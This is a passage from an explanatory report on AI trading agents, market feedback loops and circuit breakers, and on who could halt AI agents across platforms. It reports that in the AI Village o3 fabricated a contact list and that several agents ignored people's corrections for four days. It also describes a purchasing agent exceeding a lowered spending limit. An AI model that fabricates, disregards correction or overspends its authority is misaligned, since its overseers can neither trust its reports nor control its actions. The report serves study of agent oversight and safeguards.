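The 63% reduction is more robust. It stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed 14 other assumptions one at a time, though every version kept the fixed risk rules. The model also leaves out professional traders who might buy from the agents at low prices or, like the planning speculators, sell ahead of them.

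Kohli also replayed real market falls with agents added. If the agents had managed 10% of the market in 2020, the fall from peak to trough would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008 it would have been 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom. The 2020 figure may be too high, since the real prices already include the effect of funds that followed similar rules that spring.

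### When a language model decides to sell

Wang and Saxena's simulation fills part of this gap by having language models decide when to sell. They asked three models what to do with a shareholding in 36 market situations, repeating each question nine times, and built agents that gave the same answers in the same proportions. They then simulated a crash that, without any agents, lowered the price by 9.2%, about as far as the market fell in 2010.

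With 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model, the price fell 17.3%. It fell 10.8% with a Gemini model and 9.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The fall was smallest with Luna because a falling price alone did not make it sell. A mixture of all three models produced a fall of 12.8%, close to the 12.4% average of the separate results. Mixing models therefore led to a smaller fall than using DeepSeek alone but a larger one than using Gemini or Luna alone, so the choice of model mattered more in this test than the number of models.

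Speed made the crash worse. When the DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell 35.9%.

When all the agents saw the same fake headline, varying their timing did more to prevent large price falls than mixing models. With 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run, even with the three models mixed. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, this happened in only 13% of runs. Slower decisions may explain some of the improvement, since the average cycle also rose from four minutes to five and a half. With 600 agents on varied cycles, the price still fell that far in 97% of runs.

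All these numbers are for a thinly traded stock. Producing the same effect in a market ten times as deep would take roughly ten times as many agents.

### Agents trained for different goals

Agents with different goals might be less likely to sell together. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of trading agent by trial and error on hourly cryptocurrency prices. They rewarded an "arbitrageur" for steady returns, a "manipulator" for trading often and a "herd-follower" for going along with recent price trends. The herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest.

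These findings are weak evidence about feedback loops, because each agent trained alone on past prices that its trades could not change. They also come from only one training run per setup and from inspecting charts by eye. Some of the arbitrageurs learned to avoid risk by never trading at all.

Herd-followers looked much more harmful in a companion theory paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), where the agents' trades could move the price. Aldridge compared a market full of these traders, who follow the last price move, with an equally large market full of traders who bet against it. If their trades move the price about as much as ordinary news does, the two markets are equally volatile, but a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the herd-followers' market and 1.2 in the other.

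A herd-follower's bad spell lasts at most two periods, because by then it has sold everything. When tested alone, it looks like a brief source of trouble, but its sales help prolong the fall for everyone else. Aldridge also found that traders seeking a profit would join the herd rather than bet against it, so a mix of traders with different goals may not last.

### What real markets could reveal

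In Aldridge's model, herding among traders makes a price fall more likely after another fall. An observer can therefore detect herding from the order of price changes, though not from volatility. If the herd moves the price a tenth as much as ordinary news does, Aldridge's formula implies that about 2,700 observations would be enough to detect the herding with 95% reliability. In a market that never closes, that is about 16 weeks of hourly prices.

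Aldridge and colleagues used about 17,000 hours of data for each of three cryptocurrencies. One hour's return barely predicted the next, which is evidence against strong herding from hour to hour. This result does not rule out loops that begin and end within a few minutes, and it cannot separate the effects of AI agents from those of human traders.

Testing whether agents built alike amplify a shock together would take records of individual accounts, like those CFTC economists used to study the 2010 crash. Such records are starting to accumulate. Wang and Saxena report that the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. Kohli suggests that platforms protect clients' privacy by sharing only the combined total of their agents' trades. These totals would show how much the agents sold at once, but not why they sold.

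The most useful test would compare agents that share a model but have different risk settings with agents that share risk settings but run on different models. If Kohli is right, the agents with the same settings will sell together in a sharp fall, whatever models they use. If the agents with the same model sell together despite their different settings, the worry about a few dominant models is justified.

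Neither result would prove that the agents were in a loop, since both groups could be reacting to the same news. An outage at a large provider on a turbulent day would help show which is happening. If the agents still running sold less than they usually do on similarly bad news, that would suggest they normally react to the missing agents' sales as well as to the news.

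## The view that the venue's rules decide, and whether halts work

On 6 May 2010, the mutual fund's program sold E-minis by the same rule before and after the exchange's five-second pause, but the price fell before the pause and rose after it. People who think a venue's rules decide the outcome can point to similar contrasts. In the war games, a Claude Sonnet model never went to war under the basic rules, but always did when the players knew which round would be the last. In Kohli's simulated market, changing how and when the agents traded removed most of the damage without changing their opinions about shares.

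A further, practical argument for this view is that an exchange sees every order and can stop everyone at once. Loop gain depends on how strongly every program in the loop reacts, and no owner can see the other owners' code. When trading firms paused their own programs in 2010, they took buyers out of the market while the sellers carried on, whereas the exchange's pause stopped both sides.

The exchanges also undid some of the harm that evening by cancelling the trades furthest from normal prices. Many more trades at badly depressed prices stood, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The power to cancel trades can also discourage people from buying in a crash, when buyers are already scarce, because they may suspect that the exchange will take back a bargain. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* therefore welcomed plans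 for clearer rules about which trades the authorities would cancel.

### What each safeguard does to a loop

A price band stops a share from trading too far from its recent price. The SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for single shares in June 2010 and a system of bands called "limit up-limit down" in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. Sifat and Mohamad (2020) give the widths in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% or 10% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, with the narrower band for larger companies. For shares between 75 cents and $3, the band extends 20% either side.

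Inside the band, a feedback loop works as it did before. At the edge, more selling cannot lower the price, so the loop gain falls to zero until the band moves or the exchange pauses trading in the share. Because the band follows the recent price, it limits how fast a share can fall, but not how far. Without pauses, a share stuck at the lower edge of a 5% band could fall 5% every five minutes and lose 46% of its value in an hour.

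The difference between moving and fixed limits would also have mattered for the fly textbook. If Amazon had barred sellers from raising a price by more than 10% a day, bordeebook's copy would have taken about 127 days to climb from $134.97 to $23.7 million, instead of 51. A fixed ceiling on either seller's price would have ended the climb. But somebody has to choose that ceiling, and a seller with thousands of titles would need a rule for setting it, such as ten times the publisher's price. A share has no equivalent of a publisher's price, so a moving limit makes more sense on an exchange.

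A market-wide halt stops trading in everything. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the US exchanges and their advisers, explains how these halts work. Each morning a central system calculates three trigger levels, at 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close of the S&P 500. From 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second. If the index falls 7%, the exchanges halt more than 9,000 shares and funds for 15 minutes, then reopen each one with an auction. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

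The exchanges have struggled to decide how large a fall should trigger a market-wide halt. On 6 May 2010 the Dow was down about 9% at its worst, but the first trigger was a 10% fall, so there was no market-wide halt. The consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), and the exchanges lowered the triggers. But the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group later rejected a 5% trigger, because the industry had found earlier triggers too low.

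A halt gives people time, but the loop can start again unless something reduces its gain during the halt. In the example of the three investors whose programs sell at limits $1 apart, each sale lowers the price by $2, so the gain is about 2. If enough buyers return during the halt that each sale lowers the price by only 80 cents, the gain drops to 0.8 and the selling dies out. If no buyers return, the fall resumes where it stopped.

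For agents outside financial markets, Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how often an agent can act or use its tools and on how much it can spend. A rate limit gives people time to notice a loop, while a limit on the total ends it. If the two claims programs in the $100 invoice dispute could send only one filing a day, they could still spend $1,000 each. With a total budget of $50 each, they would have to stop after spending $100 between them.

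Such limits are easy to get wrong. If an agent can start other agents, the budget has to cover them too, or each new agent increases the total that can be spent. The agent also has to check its limit at the right time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Stockbrokers already run their own risk and price checks under an SEC rule, as NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* notes.

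On English Wikipedia, a bot may not edit articles until the Bot Approvals Group has approved it for a specific, well-defined task. Geiger and Halfaker describe the group as a committee of programmers and other volunteers that has existed in some form since 2004. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland submitted a 32nd task application for Addbot, asking permission to remove old language links and explaining how the bot would decide which ones to delete. After discussion, the group approved the plan within two days, and Addbot then undid 146,614 edits by other bots without any major objection.

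Review can keep a badly designed bot from running, but it can't catch a bug that appears later. CyberBot II presumably had approval, yet it was in conflict with AnomieBOT for four days. Approval may help most by ensuring that each bot has a known task and an owner people can reach. Owners must respond to complaints or risk losing their approval, and any of English Wikipedia's roughly 1,250 administrators can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions.

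### The price bands on 24 August 2015

The bands performed worst on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower during a worldwide sell-off. Exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. Those products averaged more than three halts each, so one pause was often not enough to settle the price. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

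Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. That morning, other safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares owned by the funds, so arbitrageurs had no reliable price to compare with the fund's. Delayed openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though every Nasdaq share opened on schedule.

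The bands could exclude reasonable prices. If nobody traded a share in the opening auction, the exchange centred its band halfway between the highest price a buyer was offering and the lowest price a seller would accept. Suppose those prices were $20 and $50, and the share was worth about $45. A 5% band would be centred on $35 and allow trades only between $33.25 and $36.75, well below the share's value. According to the SEC, the exchanges' analysis found that most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction. A correction took effect in July 2016.

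The ICI, which represents investment funds, blamed the trading rules rather than the funds. That position served its members' interests, but the heads of NYSE and BATS, two of the exchanges that had to apply the rules, agreed with it. The episode is good evidence that a venue's rules matter, though here they seem to have made things worse.

### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7% the market closed for the day, as BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explained in its weekly review.

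China's circuit breaker closed the market on its first day. According to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016), the first pause came at about 1:13 p.m., and prices kept falling when trading resumed. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016) reported that on 7 January the 5% pause began at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the market shut for the day at around 10:00. Investors had been able to trade for only about a quarter of an hour. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported that the regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. The regulator acknowledged that the breaker had amplified volatility.

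Setting the two limits so close together was probably a serious mistake. After the first pause, prices had to fall only another two percentage points before the market closed, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a reason to hurry. The US system leaves six points between its first and second halts, and another seven before it closes the market.

But the breaker did not cause the whole fall. By the end of that Thursday, shares were down 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the new year, but also 7% in Hong Kong, which was outside the mainland system. Something else was driving prices down across the region, and four days are too few to separate its effect from the breaker's.

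### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect". Suppose a market will close when it is down 7%, and it is already down 6%. Investors who may need cash tomorrow will want to sell now. Their sales push the price closer to the limit, which gives others a reason to do the same. The rule would then raise the loop gain as the price nears the limit, before the halt cuts it to zero.

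Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described such an effect in a theoretical model in 1994. In a later model, well-informed traders withdraw their orders when a halt seems close, which leaves fewer people to trade with. Subrahmanyam suggested making halts somewhat random so that traders could not plan around them. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that the owners of AI agents should not know exactly when a venue's circuit breaker will trip.

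The evidence is mixed. Of the 33 studies that Sifat and Mohamad list, 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. One of the 21 looked at a day in 1997 when the New York market came close to a halt, and found that traders cancelled many buy orders in the preceding nine minutes. One of the 12, a study of US Treasury bond futures, found a mild opposite effect, with prices turning back as they neared the limit. Two studies of China's 2016 breaker, both using intraday data, reached opposite conclusions.

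Most studies concern limits on single shares or futures, and many of the older ones used only daily closing prices, so counting them does little to settle whether halts work. The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the limit. A price that is already falling fast will often fall faster as it approaches any level, whether or not reaching that level triggers a halt.

Sifat and Mohamad report weaker evidence of a magnet effect in futures than in shares, and note that futures traders often have a close substitute to trade instead. A trader who can sell elsewhere has less reason to rush to sell before a halt. If that explains the difference, anyone designing a halt faces an awkward choice. Halting all the related markets would give traders more reason to rush, but leaving one open would let the loop continue there. Some of the risk of leaving one open was visible in 2016,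 when trading in sterling futures paused but the main currency market kept trading.

### The four halts of March 2020

The US market-wide breaker had tripped only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. It then tripped four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7%:

| Date | Start of the halt | After trading resumed | Change on the day |
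|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Rose to 5.5% down, then fell again | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered somewhat, then fell again | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

Under China's limits, a 7% fall would have closed the market for the rest of the day on each of these dates. On 16 March, it would have closed one second after opening.

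The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted share prices became much less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On most of the four days, the bands for single shares then paused more rises than falls. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. It reported that traders had held back from aggressive trading just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect.

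Both groups were judging safeguards that exchanges run. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account. It finds that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after the market reopened and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. But they also increased trading, and in particular brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. In a runaway loop, the return of buyers would reduce the loop's gain.

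None of this shows that a halt can stop a runaway loop between programs, because investors were selling in response to a pandemic. On three of the four days, the market ended lower than it had been when trading was halted. The halts may have made a justified fall more orderly.

The events also exposed a weakness that would matter much more in a fast loop. CME Group, where the E-mini trades, did not receive the automatic message that halted shares. Its staff joined a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute after each trigger. Around 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. This did little harm in March 2020, but at the worst of the 2010 crash far more contracts traded within seconds. Later in 2020 CME Group changed its rules so that stock index futures reopen five minutes before shares, to give share traders a price to go by.

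### Who can order a halt elsewhere

Exchanges can halt together because they have agreed on the triggers in advance. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, ask who could do the same for AI agents. They distinguish three tiers: agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have accepted common rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. In each successive tier, an agent's owner has fewer of the useful controls.

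An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop them all, but it has to prepare, for instance by making sure that shutting down one agent also shuts down any agents it has started. It also has to act in time. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it was not real. Each spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

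When several organisations use a shared exchange or marketplace, each can stop only its own agents, and none can reverse a deal alone once another company has accepted it and perhaps shipped the goods. Reid and colleagues suggest that venues watch for agents acting in unison, slow or pause them when a limit is crossed, and allow a cooling-off period before large deals become final. They do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. If one company tells its agents to use less of a shared resource, companies that give no such instruction will take what it leaves. A limit that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage.

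### Agents on the open internet

The textbook's two sellers both used Amazon, so Amazon could have imposed a price ceiling on either. If they had sold through separate websites and copied each other's prices, no single operator could have set limits for both.

This is the normal situation for agents in open environments. Reid and colleagues report that nobody has the authority to stop a chain of failures that crosses several platforms, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt that interrupted other companies' business. Bans work poorly too, because an agent with no verified identity can return under another name.

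Owners can still restrict an agent to narrow tasks and a short list of tools, or let it deal only through services they trust. If a shopping agent stops when others don't, its user often loses little, since they can buy the item later. A seller's agent that stops may lose customers to rivals that keep going, so its owner has more reason to set the limits loosely.

The conference call between the exchanges in March 2020 is a useful precedent, because it let separately run venues stop trading within about a minute of one another. But the exchanges already had agreed triggers, a list of whom to call and regulators on the line. Agent platforms would have to arrange all of that first, and stopping within a minute of one another might still be too slow.

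Payment companies may also be able to intervene. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets a merchant and the banks involved recognise when an agent has made a purchase. In principle, a card network could use such information to slow agents' spending across many websites at once. Slowing spending would not affect agents that change prices or exchange messages without paying anyone.

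Most of this is still only proposed. Reid and colleagues set out options but do not recommend laws. They also list official guidance from Singapore and from the Five Eyes intelligence partners, both published in 2026, as advice on governing single agents. Such guidance is useful to an owner, but it gives no one the power to halt other people's agents. Reid and colleagues argue that shared circuit breakers will be much cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on systems without them.

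### Rival states

According to the flash-war argument, war is more dangerous than trading because rival states have no exchange that can stop both sides. A state that restrains its own weapons is like a trading firm that pauses while others carry on. In Richardson's model, one side's restraint can end an arms race but leaves that side with fewer arms than its rival.

The treaty that Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose would deal with this by making the circuit breaker apply to everyone. The record of market halts suggests two problems. First, an exchange knows when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% because everyone accepts the same published index, but two armies would have to agree on the number of combatants or fronts while each had reasons to mislead the other. Second, nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards, as an exchange can cancel trades, so a breaker that trips late would help much less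 in war than in a market.

A military circuit breaker could also have a magnet effect. If both sides know they must scale back attacks once the fighting reaches a certain level, each has a reason to seize ground or destroy targets just before then. A low limit would leave less to gain by rushing, but false alarms and minor clashes would trip the breaker more often, and commanders who had seen it trip needlessly might be slower to obey it.
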